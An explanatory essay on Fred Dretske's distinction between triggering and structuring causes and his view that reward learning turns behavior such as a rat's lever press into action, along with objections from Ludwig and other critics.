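# Dretske's triggering and structuring causes, and learned behavior as action

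## Movement, behavior and two kinds of cause

Philosophers of action study the difference between what a person or an animal does and what merely happens in its body. In easy cases, such as booking a train ticket and shivering, planning and conscious intention mark the difference. A knee jerk and a learned lever press are harder to tell apart. A doctor taps the tendon below a patient's kneecap, and the lower leg kicks. A light comes on in a rat's cage, and the rat presses a lever that has often brought it food under that light. Both movements quickly follow a stimulus. The patient does not plan the kick, and the rat, as far as anyone knows, neither plans the press nor consciously intends it. Still, it is natural to say that the rat did something and rather unnatural to say that the patient did. What separates the two cases?

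People often make movements like the rat's. *Two Distinctions That Help to Chart the Interplay Between Conscious and Unconscious Volition* gives the example of a driver who stops automatically when a traffic light turns yellow. The driver brakes with little conscious reflection, but few people would class the braking with the knee jerk.

The American philosopher Fred Dretske (1932–2013) proposed an answer in his 1988 book *Explaining Behavior*. Very roughly, the kick and the press differ in how the nervous system came to produce them, and the press has a claim to be action because learning gave one of the rat's inner states control over its paw. The answer relies on a view of what behavior is and on a distinction between two kinds of cause. He returned to this distinction in a handbook chapter, Dretske (2010), *Triggering and Structuring Causes*.

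### Behavior as a process

Dretske starts from a contrast found in ordinary verbs. "My arm rose" reports a movement, while "I raised my arm" reports more than that. Ludwig (1993) points out in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior* that if you raise your arm, it rises, but it can rise without your raising it. The same contrast appears in requests for explanation. Someone who asks why the cup rose wants the cause of an event, while someone who asks why you lifted it seems to want an explanation of a causal process that begins in you and ends with the cup in the air.

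The same contrast can be drawn for animals, without any talk of "I". Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, compare a rat that presses a lever when the light goes on with a rat whose paw an experimenter moves. The paw might follow exactly the same path in both cases, but only the first rat has behaved, because only its movement has its main cause inside the rat.

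Dretske defines behavior as the process in which an internal state, C, causes a bodily movement, M. The movement is the visible product of the process and only one part of it. Behavior that extends beyond the body begins the same way. When someone switches on a computer, C causes the arm to move, and the process continues to the switch and the machine.

One could accept everything said about the rat and still prefer a simpler definition, on which behavior is movement with the right sort of internal cause. The two definitions pick out the same occasions but differ on what it takes to explain behavior. If the rat's behavior is the movement of its paw, then C causes the behavior, and we can explain it by finding C and tracing the nerve signals from C to the paw. If the behavior is C's causing M, then C is part of the behavior. Finding C tells us what the process consists of, but we can still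 ask why a state of that kind leads to a movement of this kind. Most of what is distinctive in Dretske's position depends on there being this further question.

The definition is broad. Ludwig remarks that one might loosely credit a thermostat with behavior when it turns on a heater. A knee jerk probably qualifies too, because although the tap comes from outside, the nerve signal that contracts the thigh muscle comes from the patient's own spinal cord. One could reply that the tap is the more prominent cause, which would make the patient more like the rat whose paw the experimenter moves, and the definition doesn't clearly settle this. So the process view alone cannot separate the kick from the press. It does split the question "why did that behavior occur?" into two, and the kick and the press differ on only one of them.

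### The thermostat and the garage door

Lockery and Stich illustrate the distinction with a thermostat wired to a garage door opener. You are at a friend's house on a warming day when the automatic garage door opens. One explanation describes the mechanism. The rising temperature bent a metal strip in the thermostat, which closed a circuit and sent current to the door's motor. A physicist could describe this process in as much detail as needed.

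After hearing all of it, you would probably still wonder why the thermostat operates the garage door rather than the furnace, the air conditioner or the doorbell. More physics of bending strips won't explain that. Perhaps your friend found that an open garage cools the house, or the dog likes to go out in warm weather, or somebody did it as a joke. Any of these would explain how the house came to have this arrangement, but not how the warmth started the motor.

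The warming of the room is the triggering cause, the event that sets the process off now. The structuring cause is whatever made the system one in which warmth opens the garage door. Someone looking for the structuring cause wants to know "what caused C to cause M rather than something else", as Dretske puts it in his 1988 book (quoted in Potter and Mitchell 2025, *Beyond Mechanism*). Each cause can change without the other. Without the warm afternoon, the door would not open at that moment. If the afternoon were warm but the wires ran to the doorbell, the strip would still bend, but the bell would ring and the door would stay shut.

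Dretske (2004), in *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior*, illustrates the distinction with a computer. Moving the mouse is the triggering cause of the cursor's movement on the screen, and the hardware and programming are the structuring causes. Someone whose cursor jumps may want to know that the cat touched the mouse. But if the cursor goes left whenever the mouse goes right, the user needs to know about the settings, not what moved the mouse on any one occasion.

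Dretske uses the term "structuring cause" loosely. He defines structuring causes as events, but his example is a computer's hardware and programming conditions, which are standing features of the machine. He lets the term cover both a standing arrangement and the earlier event that produced it, so "the wiring" of a thermostat can mean the wires in the wall or the electrician's work in putting them there. This ambiguity doesn't matter for thermostats, but it matters a good deal for animals, because Dretske's account of action needs the history of the wiring, and someone could agree that the present wiring of a rat's brain explains its behavior while denying that the history adds anything.

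### What a structuring cause is relative to

The same event can be a triggering cause of one effect and a structuring cause of another. Suppose an electrician connects a thermostat to a heater in June. The electrician's hand movements immediately connect the two, and they are the triggering cause of that event. In January the temperature in the house falls below 68 degrees Fahrenheit, the setting in Ludwig's example, and the heater comes on. The hand movements in June are a structuring cause of the heater's coming on.

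Ludwig draws the general lesson that a structuring cause is always relative to a type of effect (here, the heater's coming on) and to a background condition that the trigger needs if it is to produce that effect (here, the connection). In schematic form:

- a trigger T produces an effect of type E only while a condition B holds;
- S is a structuring cause of T's producing E if S brought B about.

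S therefore contributes to the same event as T. The electrician helped cause the heater to come on in January by causing something that was necessary for the cold to have that effect.

A skeptic might say that B is mere background, and that calling its origin a "cause" stretches the word. Many conditions have to hold for any event to happen, and people rarely mention most of them, such as the weakness of the glass when a ball smashes a window. Potter and Mitchell reply that people leave out the strength of glass because it is generic and familiar, whereas the connections between neurons vary from one cell to the next and change with experience. These connections help determine which patterns of input will make a given neuron fire, so somebody who knew every signal arriving at a neuron, but nothing about its connections, could not say whether it would fire. That seems a good enough reason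 to ask where the connections came from.

Biologists and researchers who study conditioning draw a related distinction between proximate and ultimate causes. According to *Behavior analysis and behavioral neuroscience*, proximate causes explain how a stimulus evokes neural changes that in turn evoke behavior, while ultimate causes explain why the organism has that behavior at all. Ultimate causes include natural selection, which acts on the species, and conditioning, which acts on the individual during its life.

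The tap and the light are both triggering causes, and both act through the nervous system, but the structuring causes differ. Natural selection gave the patient a spinal cord that produces a kick when the tendon is stretched, without any learning. The rat's own history of pressing and eating built the link between this light and this lever, which it did not inherit. It takes a further argument to explain why a history of learning should make behavior into action when a history of natural selection does not.

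### Reasons in competition with neurons

Dretske wanted the distinction to address a problem about explaining human behavior. Lockery and Stich retell his example, in which a man called Fred gets up from the living room and walks into the kitchen. Fred can explain that he went because he was thirsty and thought there was still a beer in the fridge. But his legs moved because his muscles contracted, and his muscles contracted because of electrical impulses from the central nervous system. Biologists may one day trace the whole chain. If neurobiology fully explains the movement, Fred's thirst and his belief about the beer seem to have nothing left to explain. Dretske notes that the final explanation of what people do would then seem to come from biologists, with no part for psychology.

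Donald Davidson argued in his 1963 essay *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* that the reasons for which a person acts are causes of the action. Dretske begins from the same thesis, according to *Dretske on how reasons explain behavior* (2010). Ludwig distinguishes two things that an explanation by reasons does. It shows what counted in favor of the behavior from the agent's point of view, and it explains causally why this behavior occurred when some other, or none, might have. Neurobiology does not compete with the first, so a philosopher could keep that part and give up the causal explanation. Dretske cannot do this because he holds that reasons are causes.

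*Metaphysical worries*, a reply to a critic in a debate about what intentions are for, extends the difficulty from bodily movements to thoughts that cause other thoughts. Suppose that an intention to go to London on Monday leads to an intention to buy a train ticket. Each intention has a physical basis in the brain, and the physical basis of the first seems to be enough to cause the physical basis of the second. If so, the fact that the first intention was about London seems to play no part in causing the second. Philosophers call this the causal exclusion problem. Anyone who holds that everything is physical, but that mental properties are distinct from physical properties, faces this problem, so giving up belief in an immaterial soul does not solve it.

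Optogenetics, a technique from 2005, has since made the problem more concrete. Experimenters use light to switch chosen neurons on or off in a living animal. Potter and Mitchell describe the typical result: activating the right cells reliably produces a certain behavior, even in a setting where it makes no sense, and silencing them makes the behavior falter. Researchers often write that such neurons "drive" behavior, for instance that a group of cells in the hypothalamus drives appetitive behavior in mice. Potter and Mitchell trace this way of talking to early research on reflexes, in which a sensory signal sets off one neuron after another. On that model, everything an animal does works like the knee jerk. The lever press then differs from the kick only in complexity, and beliefs and desires play no causal role in either.

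Dretske replies that the two explanations explain different things. The neural events that trigger a movement explain why it happens when it does. Fred's reasons explain why, in a man like Fred, an inner state of that sort produces steps toward the kitchen rather than some other movement. A complete account of the impulses and contractions would not explain this, just as a complete account of the bending strip would not explain why the thermostat runs the garage door. Potter and Mitchell make much the same point about optogenetics. An experimenter who can switch a behavior on has found a trigger, but the trigger works only because of how the rest of the nervous system is organized, which the experiment does not explain. *Metaphysical worries* also favors Dretske's approach, on the ground that the physical and psychological explanations can both be true without competing, but finds it underdeveloped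 on the flexibility of human behavior.

The distinction between triggering and structuring causes allows reasons to explain behavior, but it doesn't establish that they do. Neuroscience can study structuring causes as well as triggering ones, and might one day describe, synapse by synapse, how training linked a rat's response to light with the movement of its paw. A structuring cause also need not involve the system's own reasons. The thermostat opens the garage door because of what your friend wanted, and Lockery and Stich note that this makes it a poor model of the mind, since the friend's own beliefs and goals remain unexplained. Nobody wired the rat, so Dretske has to show that one of its inner states came to control its paw because of what that state indicated about the world. He also has to answer critics who hold that, even then, meaning plays no causal role.

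## Dretske's view: learning gives inner states control over movement

Dretske thinks that ordinary learning by reward did for the rat what your friend's wiring did for the garage door. Lockery and Stich retell his account of the rat with four letters:

- F is a condition in the world (the light is on).
- C is a state inside the rat that occurs when the light is on.
- M is a movement (the paw presses the lever).
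- R is what the movement brings (food).

Before training begins, an inner state of the animal (C) indicates that the light is on (F). During training, food follows the movement (M) only when the light is on, and this gradually makes C a cause of M. C thereby acquires the function of indicating F. From then on, C can misrepresent the light, and Dretske counts it as a simple belief that the light is on.

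### Indication

Dretske wanted to start from something that does not already involve a mind, and he chose information. He thought of it as part of the natural world, present before there were any creatures to use it, and as the raw material of minds. In *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, Dretske (1983) complains that cognitive scientists often treat information as something conscious agents impose on meaningless events. This approach assumes the ability that needs explaining.

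Tree rings are a simple case of indication. If the fifth ring in a trunk is unusually wide, that indicates that the tree grew well in its fifth year, even if nobody looks at the ring. Indication here consists only in the fact that the ring's width depends on how the tree grew.

The 1983 paper gives an exact definition, in terms of a signal that "carries the information" that something is the case. Rupert, in *Representation and Mental Representation*, treats this as the same relation that Dretske later calls indication. A signal r carries the information that s is F when

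P(s is F | r, k) = 1, while P(s is F | k) < 1.

Here k stands for what the receiver already knows about the possibilities. The first part requires that s is certain to be F, given the signal. The second requires that this was not already certain. So a car's fuel gauge carries the information that there is gas in the tank only if the probability that there is gas, given the reading, is 1.

Dretske has three reasons for requiring a probability of 1 rather than, say, 0.9. First, if 0.9 were enough, a signal might make it 0.91 probable that a ball is red and 0.91 probable that it is heavy, but less than 0.9 probable that it is both. The signal would then carry each piece of information without carrying the two together, which Dretske finds unacceptable. Second, information would be lost along a chain. A photocopy of a photocopy should preserve what was on the original page, but if each step is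 only 0.91 reliable, the two steps together may be only about 0.83 reliable. Third, if someone draws a ball at random from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones, you don't know that the ball is red, however good the odds, and Dretske sees no reason to say that you have the information that it is.

Very little in nature is certain, which is an obvious worry for Dretske's requirement. Dretske was aware of this, and Ludwig notes that Dretske states the requirement relative to fixed background conditions, so a gauge need not be reliable in a car with a cut wire. Lockery and Stich ask only for a strong correlation, which seems to be enough for the rat. A state that occurred 98 times in the light for every 2 times in the dark would still be a good guide to when pressing is rewarded.

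The strict definition excludes lucky correlations. If your phone happened to ring whenever a stranger across town called a friend, its ringing would carry no information about the stranger's call, because nothing about the call makes your phone ring. The rat's C meets this requirement because light reaches the eye, and the eye changes the state of the brain.

A state cannot indicate something false. If the light is off, nothing in the rat indicates that it is on. Dretske says that false information is no more a kind of information than a decoy duck is a kind of duck. Indication is also very common. A sound that carries the information that the doorbell is ringing may also carry the information that someone is pressing the button. Similarly, C presumably indicates both that the bulb is lit and that current is flowing through it. Lockery and Stich point out that the rat probably has many inner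 states that all indicate the light.

Belief differs from correlation because beliefs can be false and a creature does not believe everything that its bodily states correlate with. Dretske thinks learning accounts for this difference.

### Recruitment

On the rat's first day in the box, the light comes on and C occurs, but the rat does not press the lever. C has no influence over the paw yet. Eventually the rat happens to press the lever while the light is on, perhaps while exploring, and food arrives. The rat gets food only if it presses while the light is on.

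Over many trials, learning gradually makes the inner state C a cause of the movement M, because of what C indicates. Dretske calls this process recruitment.

The word "because" matters most here, and we can test it by changing what the food depends on. The rat also has inner states that indicate sounds. Suppose the experimenter had delivered food for presses made during a tone, whether or not the light was on. The state that indicates the tone would then have gained control over the paw, and C would not. Lockery and Stich make the same point about a rat with several indicators and several possible movements, where the indicator of the light gains control because the food depends on the light. So what C indicates helps explain why C, rather than some other state, came to move the paw.

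Rupert describes an opera singer whose voice breaks a glass. The sounds she sings have a meaning, but the glass may well have broken because of their physical properties alone, and it would have broken even if the words had meant something else. Dretske accepts that, on any one occasion, C's physical properties likewise move the paw. But if C had indicated something else, such as a truck passing outside the laboratory, the training would not have connected it to the paw. What C indicates is therefore part of the structuring cause of the rat's behavior.

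An engineer likewise connects a thermostat's metal strip to the heater because the strip's curvature indicates the temperature. The connection in the rat, unlike the one in the thermostat, doesn't depend on anybody's purposes. The experimenter designed the box, but only arranged for food to follow presses in the light. No one chose C from among the rat's brain states or connected it to anything. A rat in a barn could learn in much the same way, with nobody arranging the lesson, that nudging a loose board spills grain when the farmer's lamp is lit.

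### Function and error

Theories that explain meaning by causes have a persistent problem explaining error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of an inner symbol that is supposed to mean dogs. Dogs cause the symbol to occur, and that seems to be why it means dogs. But a blow to the head might also cause it, and nobody wants to conclude that it means blows to the head. These theories need a way to distinguish the causes that fix the meaning from those that don't.

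Dretske identifies representations by their function. When learning recruits an inner state C as a cause of movement M because C indicates a condition F, C acquires the function of indicating F. C then represents F, and it keeps this function even when it fails to indicate F.

A fuel gauge has the function of indicating how much gas is in the tank. If the needle sticks at half while the tank runs dry, it no longer indicates the amount of gas, but that is still its function, so the gauge is wrong. Tree rings have no such function. If a disease made a tree grow a wide ring in a bad year, the ring would not be wrong, though a botanist might draw the wrong conclusion from it.

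Suppose that, after the rat's training, the experimenter unplugs the bulb and shines a flashlight into the box in a way that happens to produce C. The rat presses and gets nothing. Before training, C's occurring without the light would not have been an error, just as the diseased tree's wide ring is not one. After training, C has the function of indicating that the light is on, so it misrepresents the rat's situation when the light is off. C's history has changed between these two occasions, but its physical makeup need not differ, apart from its new connection to the paw.

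A state's function also narrows what it represents. Rupert imagines someone who sometimes mistakes horses for cows. On the strict definition, the state that occurs when this person sees a cow carries only the information that a cow or a horse is present, since either could have produced it. Suppose the state came to control fetching a milking stool, and this succeeded because cows were present. The state then acquired the function of indicating cows, so the person is mistaken when a horse produces it at dusk. If success had depended on horses instead, the same state might have come to control fetching a saddle and to represent horses. Philosophers dispute whether success and failure always settle so neatly what a state represents.

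Dretske's main aim was to show that meaning makes a difference to behavior, and the timing of these changes matters to that aim. He holds that C gets "a genuine meaning, at the very moment when" its indicating F comes to explain something, so C has no meaning of this kind until what it indicates has helped to give it control over a movement. If a theory gave C a meaning first, that meaning could easily turn out to make no difference, as with the singer and the glass.

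### Belief and desire

Dretske borrows his view of belief from the philosophers Frank Ramsey and David Armstrong, who thought of a belief as a map "by means of which we steer". Before training, C carried information about the light, but that information did not affect what the rat did with the lever. After training, C both represents the light and steers the paw. Dretske concludes that C is a belief that the light is on, or at least what Lockery and Stich call a "proto-belief".

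This is a very thin sort of belief. The rat need not know what a lamp is, or be able to draw conclusions by combining the belief with others. Still, the belief's content can be true or false, and it helps explain what the rat does. According to Ludwig, Dretske takes these to be the essential properties of a genuine belief.

A belief about the light would not explain the pressing by itself. A second rat could be identical except that food strengthens no connection in its brain. The light comes on, C occurs, the rat happens to press, and food drops into the tray, but the rat is no more likely to press next time. This rat has C, M and R but never acquires the behavior, and we might say it has no interest in the food.

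Dretske identifies desire with what the second rat lacks. According to Ludwig, Dretske defines a pure desire for R as a tendency for a link to form between an indicator and M when M results in R while the indicator occurs. "Pure" excludes desires that a creature has only because it believes the thing will help it get something else. On this view, the rat's desire for food is its readiness to be changed by food. The rat doesn't need a picture of food in its head to have this desire. It is a desire for food, rather than water or warmth, because food makes the link form.

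Belief and desire therefore both help explain why C causes M in this rat. C causes M partly because C indicated the light, and partly because the rat was disposed to form such a link when pressing brought food. If Dretske is right, someone who says that the rat pressed the lever because it believed the light was on and wanted food is giving both parts of a structuring cause in everyday words.

However, the everyday words can suggest more than Dretske's account provides. When Fred goes to the kitchen for a beer, he presumably believes that walking there is a way to get one. Dretske's account doesn't require the rat to have a similar belief about pressing. The box delivers food when the rat presses in the light, and this fact shaped the link between C and M, but no state of the rat has to represent it. The link can still guide the rat well as long as the box stays the same.

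### The conditions for action

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, condenses the account into three conditions. With the letters used for the rat, an output of type M is an action only if:

1. Inner states of some type C are correlated with a feature F of the environment.
2. The system learns to produce outputs of type M when it is in C-states.
3. This learning happens partly because C-states are correlated with F.

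These conditions concern types of state and types of output. A particular output of type M is an action when a C-state causes it by the route that learning established, and a system that performs actions is an agent.

Butlin's example is a bird that learns to eat red pellets. To learn this, the bird's visual system must enter a certain kind of state when red pellets are in view, which meets the first condition. While exploring, the bird pecks at some red pellets and eats them. They taste good, and a connection forms between the visual state and the pecking, so the bird comes to eat red pellets selectively, which meets the second condition. The third is met because pecking was rewarded when red pellets were present, which is when the visual state occurred. When the bird next sees a red pellet and pecks at it, the pecking is an action, and in Dretske's terms the bird thinks that there is a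 red pellet in front of it.

The third condition adds a requirement to the second, though it can look like a restatement. Suppose that a surgeon, for reasons unconnected with pellets, gradually strengthened the pathway between the bird's visual state and its pecking by electrical stimulation. The visual state would still be correlated with red pellets, and the bird would come to peck when in that state. We might loosely call this learning. But the stimulation would have had the same effect whatever the visual state was correlated with, so the state's correlation with red pellets would explain nothing about the pecking. On Dretske's view, the pecking would therefore not be action, even though an onlooker could not tell it from the pecking of the bird that learned by eating.

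How the movement is produced also matters. A bird that has learned to eat red pellets might have a seizure that makes its head jerk down onto one. The movement might be a perfect peck, and the bird has the right learning history, but that history did not produce the movement on this occasion.

Butlin stresses that a thought has to cause behavior in virtue of its content. Otherwise, what the thought is about might play no part in moving a limb, just as the meaning of the singer's words plays no part in breaking the glass. In the bird's case, the content rests on a correlation that helped build the connection from the visual state to the pecking. Dretske has this role for content in mind when he describes action as behavior that thought controls or governs.

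### Between the reflex and the plan

Butlin reads Dretske as offering a theory of minimal agency, which looks for the most basic difference between things that act and things that don't. Its conditions don't include the human abilities that often interest philosophers of agency, such as making plans, cooperating and reflecting on one's own motives. The bird doesn't have to be consciously aware of the red pellet, weigh eating against waiting, or form an intention to eat. Thought has to control the movement, but "thought" here means only an inner state that represents something, and "control" means that the state causes the movement because of how learning shaped it.

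The driver who brakes at a yellow light with little conscious reflection therefore seems to be acting, and for the same reason as the rat. During months of lessons and practice in which it mattered that the light was yellow, an inner state indicating the yellow light came to control the driver's foot. An instructor may also have explained what yellow means, which would make the driver's history richer than the rat's. But the account doesn't need the driver to recall any of that history at the intersection.

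The knee jerk meets the first condition, because the nerve signal behind the kick is correlated with the stretching of the thigh muscle, but it fails the second, because the patient never learned to kick. Thermostats also fail the second condition, because an engineer connected the strip to the heater. Butlin reports that in a 1999 paper Dretske used the example of the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change color at the height of summer. The plant must have some inner state that is correlated with the season and causes the change, but it did not learn to change color. Dretske's exclusion of links that come from evolution or design is one of the most disputed parts of his view.

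The line between inborn and learned behavior is less sharp than these examples suggest. Rupert notes that, for Dretske, reinforcement can also maintain an indicator's control over a movement when that control was innate. A chick might hatch with a tendency to peck at small round things. If it keeps pecking at grain because grain turns out to be food, and stops pecking at pebbles because they aren't, the pecking at grain may become action even though learning did not create it. A reflex that continues regardless of its results would not be action. So it may be better to ask whether a behavior persists because of its results for the individual than whether it is inborn or learned.

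Dretske's account is also meant to cover actions at the other end of the range, such as booking a train ticket after thinking about dates and prices, since he set out to explain how Fred's reasons led him to go to the kitchen. The rat and the bird are much easier cases because in each of them one inner state is linked to one trained movement. A belief about train times isn't linked to any particular movement, so the account needs further work to cover beliefs of that kind.

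### From information to agency

Dretske had linked belief to learning well before 1988. In the 1983 paper, which summarizes a 1981 book, he describes beliefs in terms of inner structures, presumably in the nervous system, that have acquired an information-carrying role through learning. The types of these structures are concepts. A false belief results when a particular instance fails to carry the information that structures of its type developed to carry. The paper's main question is how a physical state could be about something and amount to knowledge.

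*Explaining Behavior* keeps the link between learning and content and adds an account of what content does. It ties a state's function to the state's control over movement, so that the same learning process gives the state its meaning and something for that meaning to explain. Conditioning is central to the book, and the rat in its box is the model. According to Rupert, Dretske says there that learning must depend on the use of inner indicators for it to be plausible that facts about what they indicate explain behavior.

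Butlin reports that Dretske (1993), in *Can intelligence be artificial?*, denied that there could be genuine artificial intelligence. Dretske argued that genuine intelligence has to be a product of learning, and that what is artificial is not. Butlin finds this odd, because *Explaining Behavior* mentions learning in connectionist systems, which are networks of simple connected units that change with training. The argument looks strongest if "artificial" describes the particular links that a designer has put into a machine, like the thermostat's wiring. It is much weaker against a machine that forms its own links after a designer has built it.

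*Comments on can intelligence be artificial?* (1993), a reply published in the same journal, challenges a more basic part of the argument. Dretske assumes that a representational state can govern a system's behavior by its content only if the system acquired that state through suitable interaction with its environment. The reply distinguishes between a system acquiring a representational state and an existing state becoming representational. For example, the rat had C all along, and training turned C into a representation. If so, an engineer could install states in a machine that do not yet represent anything but are "destined" to do so once the machine begins to interact with the world, and the engineer could predict what they would come to represent. This seems right as far as it goes, but it leaves most of Dretske's view intact, because experience would still have to turn the installed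 states into representations.

The 1999 paper is more directly about agency. Besides the scarlet gilia example, it contains the clearest version of the idea that thought must govern behavior. Dretske argues that a creature could have thoughts and do things without being an agent, if its thoughts don't explain what it does. The paper adds little to the mechanism he described in 1988, but it shifts attention from how reasons can be causes to which systems act at all. Butlin's three conditions answer the second question.

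By his 2004 paper, Dretske was stating the position in terms of facts, writing that representational facts can be structuring causes of behavior even though biological events trigger it. In the rat example, though, the fact that helped connect C to the paw was that C indicated the light, which was already true before C represented anything.

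## The objection that meaning does none of the causing

If you put a coin in a vending machine, a can of cola drops out. The machine responds to the coin's size, shape and density, not to its being money, so a worthless metal disk that matched the coin in these respects would also get you a can. Whether something is money depends on facts outside it, such as who minted it and what people will accept in payment.

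Dretske used this comparison to describe a view of the mind that worried him. A belief is a brain state, but its meaning depends on facts outside the brain, such as what the state has indicated. If beliefs are like coins, a belief moves the body through its electrical and chemical properties, and its meaning makes no difference to what the body does. Lalor (1997), in *It Is What You Think*, quotes a 1990 paper in which Dretske makes the same point with a brick that breaks a window. The brick may have come from Hoboken, but that has nothing to do with why the window broke.

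Dretske found this result unacceptable. *Dretske and the causality of reasons* quotes his 1989 statement that a theory on which a thing's meaning is not causally relevant "can be rejected at the outset". Critics have held his own theory to this standard. Several of them grant that learning connected C to the rat's paw because of what C indicated, but deny that C's meaning had any part in this.

In the case of Fred's walk to the kitchen, his thirst seemed to have nothing left to explain because his neurons already explained everything. The example of coins in a vending machine raises a different worry. It suggests that meaning is the wrong kind of property to cause bodily movement, whether or not something else causes it. According to Ludwig, Dretske did not clearly separate these worries in *Explaining Behavior*. He acknowledged this in his replies in *Dretske and His Critics* (1991), a collection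 of essays on his work, and agreed that his account should mainly address the worry about meaning.

O’Brien, in *How Does Mind Matter?*, states that worry as three claims, each of them plausible, that cannot all be true:

1. Mental states cause behavior in virtue of their content.
2. The brain's intrinsic properties, meaning those it has regardless of its surroundings, do not determine that content.
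3. The brain causes behavior in virtue of its intrinsic properties.

Some philosophers give up the second claim and look for a "narrow" kind of content that depends only on what is in the head. O'Brien reports the usual complaint that this isn't really content, because a thought about an apple has to be about a fruit. In *How Reasons Explain Behaviour* (1996), Dretske also rejected Paul Noordhof's compromise that content depends partly on intrinsic properties. Dretske's own answer is, in effect, that the third claim is true of triggering causes but leaves out structuring ones.

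The vending machine shows how this might work. A disk the size of a coin releases a can and a disk twice as large does nothing, presumably because disks of the first size are money and the owner wanted money. If the mint had issued larger coins, the manufacturer would have cut a larger slot. So the value of coins helps to explain why the machine responds to their size, even though value plays no part in releasing any particular can. Dretske wants to say the same about meaning and the rat's behavior.

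### The timing argument

Coins were money before anyone built a machine to take them, but on Dretske's account C gets the function of indicating the light, and with it a meaning, only by coming to cause presses. Ludwig argues that C already causes presses by the time it represents anything, so how it came to cause them is explained by its earlier indicating of the light, not by its representing the light.

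Even when learning is gradual, the function that gives C its meaning makes no difference to how training strengthens C's connection to the paw. Suppose that C gains weak control of the paw after 20 trials and acquires its function then, but training continues for another 200. C represents the light throughout those 200 trials. Suppose also that a surgeon produces the same weak connection in a second rat, where C indicates the light but does not yet have the function of doing so. Food would strengthen the connection at the same rate in both rats, because it would arrive on the same occasions.

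Another reply is that C had a meaning before training. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, by 1988 Dretske no longer required learning for all content, only for content that can explain behavior. So natural selection might have given some state in the rat's visual system the function of indicating light before the rat ever saw the box. That meaning would come early enough. But suppose that in one rat the state is faulty and occurs whenever a tone sounds, whether or not the light is on, and that food depends on the tone. Learning would connect the state to the paw because the state indicates the tone, and its inherited function would again cause nothing.

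The order of events makes Ludwig's problem easy to see, but it probably isn't the source of the problem. Learning is sensitive to what a state indicates, not to what it is supposed to indicate. On Dretske's account, C gets its meaning at the very moment when its indicating the light begins to explain something, but it doesn't follow that the meaning does the explaining.

### "B because B because D"

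Ludwig also puts the objection as a short formal argument about four statements. Applied to the rat, they are:

- A: C causes M.
- B: C causes some bodily movement.
- D: C indicated that the light was on.
- E: C causes some bodily movement because C indicated that the light was on.

E is Ludwig's rendering of what it is, on Dretske's account, for C to represent that the light is on. The argument then has five steps:

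1. Whatever explains A also explains B.
2. A because E. (This is Dretske's claim that C's meaning explains the behavior.)
3. So B because E.
4. E is the statement that B because D.
5. So B because B because D.

Ludwig calls the last line, line 5, nonsense. An explanation has to cite something true, so if line 5 is true, it is true that D explains B. But if D explains B, Ludwig argues, the fact that D explains B does not explain B, and line 5 is false. A claim that is false if it is true is false, so Dretske has to give up the claim in line 2.

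Line 1 fails for many everyday explanations. Suppose a customer in a café orders tea because the coffee machine is broken. The broken machine doesn't explain why she orders a drink at all, since she would have ordered one anyway. Dretske is well placed to make this reply, because he asks why C causes M rather than something else. The fact that pressing was rewarded with food may explain why C causes pressing rather than sniffing, without explaining why C causes any movement at all.

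But this doesn't help Dretske much. E mentions only "some bodily movement", so, as Ludwig points out, it can't explain why C causes presses in particular, especially since one belief can lead to very different behavior in different circumstances. Dretske could put the presses into the definition, so that E becomes "C causes M because C indicated that the light was on". Line 2 would then already have the form "A because A because D", so Ludwig would no longer need line 1.

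So the argument depends on Ludwig's final claim, that a fact about what explains B cannot itself explain B. Suppose a man's skin is red because he is sunburned. Sunburned skin is, roughly, skin that is red because of the sun, so his skin is red because his skin is red because of the sun. That is clumsy but not nonsense, and a doctor who diagnoses sunburn has told the man something, since the redness might have come from an allergy. Line 5 can be informative in the same way. If you suspected that a surgeon had connected C to the rat's paw, you would learn something from being told that C moves the paw because it represents the light.

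Still, the sun made the skin red, not the property of being sunburned. Ludwig thinks line 5 goes wrong because Dretske's account confuses the features that do the causing with facts about which features explain what. The sunburn case suggests that he is right, though "nonsense" is too strong. An explanation that cites C's meaning can be true and worth giving even if the meaning causes nothing.

### Meaning as a pointer

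Dretske seems to have accepted something close to this. He commented on an earlier version of Ludwig's paper at the 1991 meeting of the Society for Philosophy and Psychology, and Ludwig records the reply in a note. Dretske said that C's representational properties did not cause C to gain control of M, but that they help explain it because they point to the properties that did. "The rat believes the light is on" would direct us to the fact that C indicated the light in the past, much as "sunburn" directs us to the sun.

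Ludwig finds this implausible. He asks why, if meaning only points to past facts about indication, people talk about beliefs instead of citing those facts directly. A fairly good answer is that few people know anything about a rat's inner states, and C indicated many things at once anyway. Saying that the rat believes the light is on picks out the fact that mattered to the training and conveys that it mattered. This seems useful enough to explain why people talk about beliefs.

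Ludwig's other complaint is harder to answer. Dretske had set out to show that reasons are causally relevant to behavior, but if they are only pointers, they are not structuring causes and are not causally relevant to behavior at all. By his own 1989 standard, he should have rejected the pointer view at the outset. He doesn't seem to have settled on that view, since in 2004 he was again writing that representational facts can be structuring causes.

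The obvious way for Dretske to make meaning a cause is to say that C represents whatever it has indicated, since past indication did the causing. Ludwig replies that almost everything would then have meaning. Any object that has lasted for a while has indicated something, and tree rings would represent past weather just as the rat's C represents the light. Dretske avoided this result by requiring that what C indicated should explain C's control over a movement. But according to Ludwig, this same requirement makes meaning unfit to explain the movement.

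*Dretske and the causality of reasons* instead drops the standard, arguing that reasons can help explain what someone does without causing it. In its example, a man is about to cycle to a friend's house when his wife asks him to post a letter. Asked later in court what he was doing there, he might say that he was on his way to his friend's house and his wife had asked him to post a letter. The trip is part of his explanation, but his wife's request and his wish to please her led him to post the letter. The example is not very convincing. His wife would not have asked him without the trip, so the trip looks like another cause.

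The same paper has a more interesting argument about language. Dretske compares a thermostat that turns on the furnace because the room is cold with a duke who stands up because the queen has come in. English uses "because" for both. The Dutch word *doordat* fits the thermostat but would make the duke sound like an automaton, while *aangezien* fits the duke but would suggest that the thermostat had thought about it. This is some evidence that giving a reason and giving a cause are different activities, but it doesn't show that reasons aren't causes, since a language can have a special word for one kind of cause. Dretske also needs more than a difference in kind, because he wants to know whether the duke would have stood up if his brain state had meant something else.

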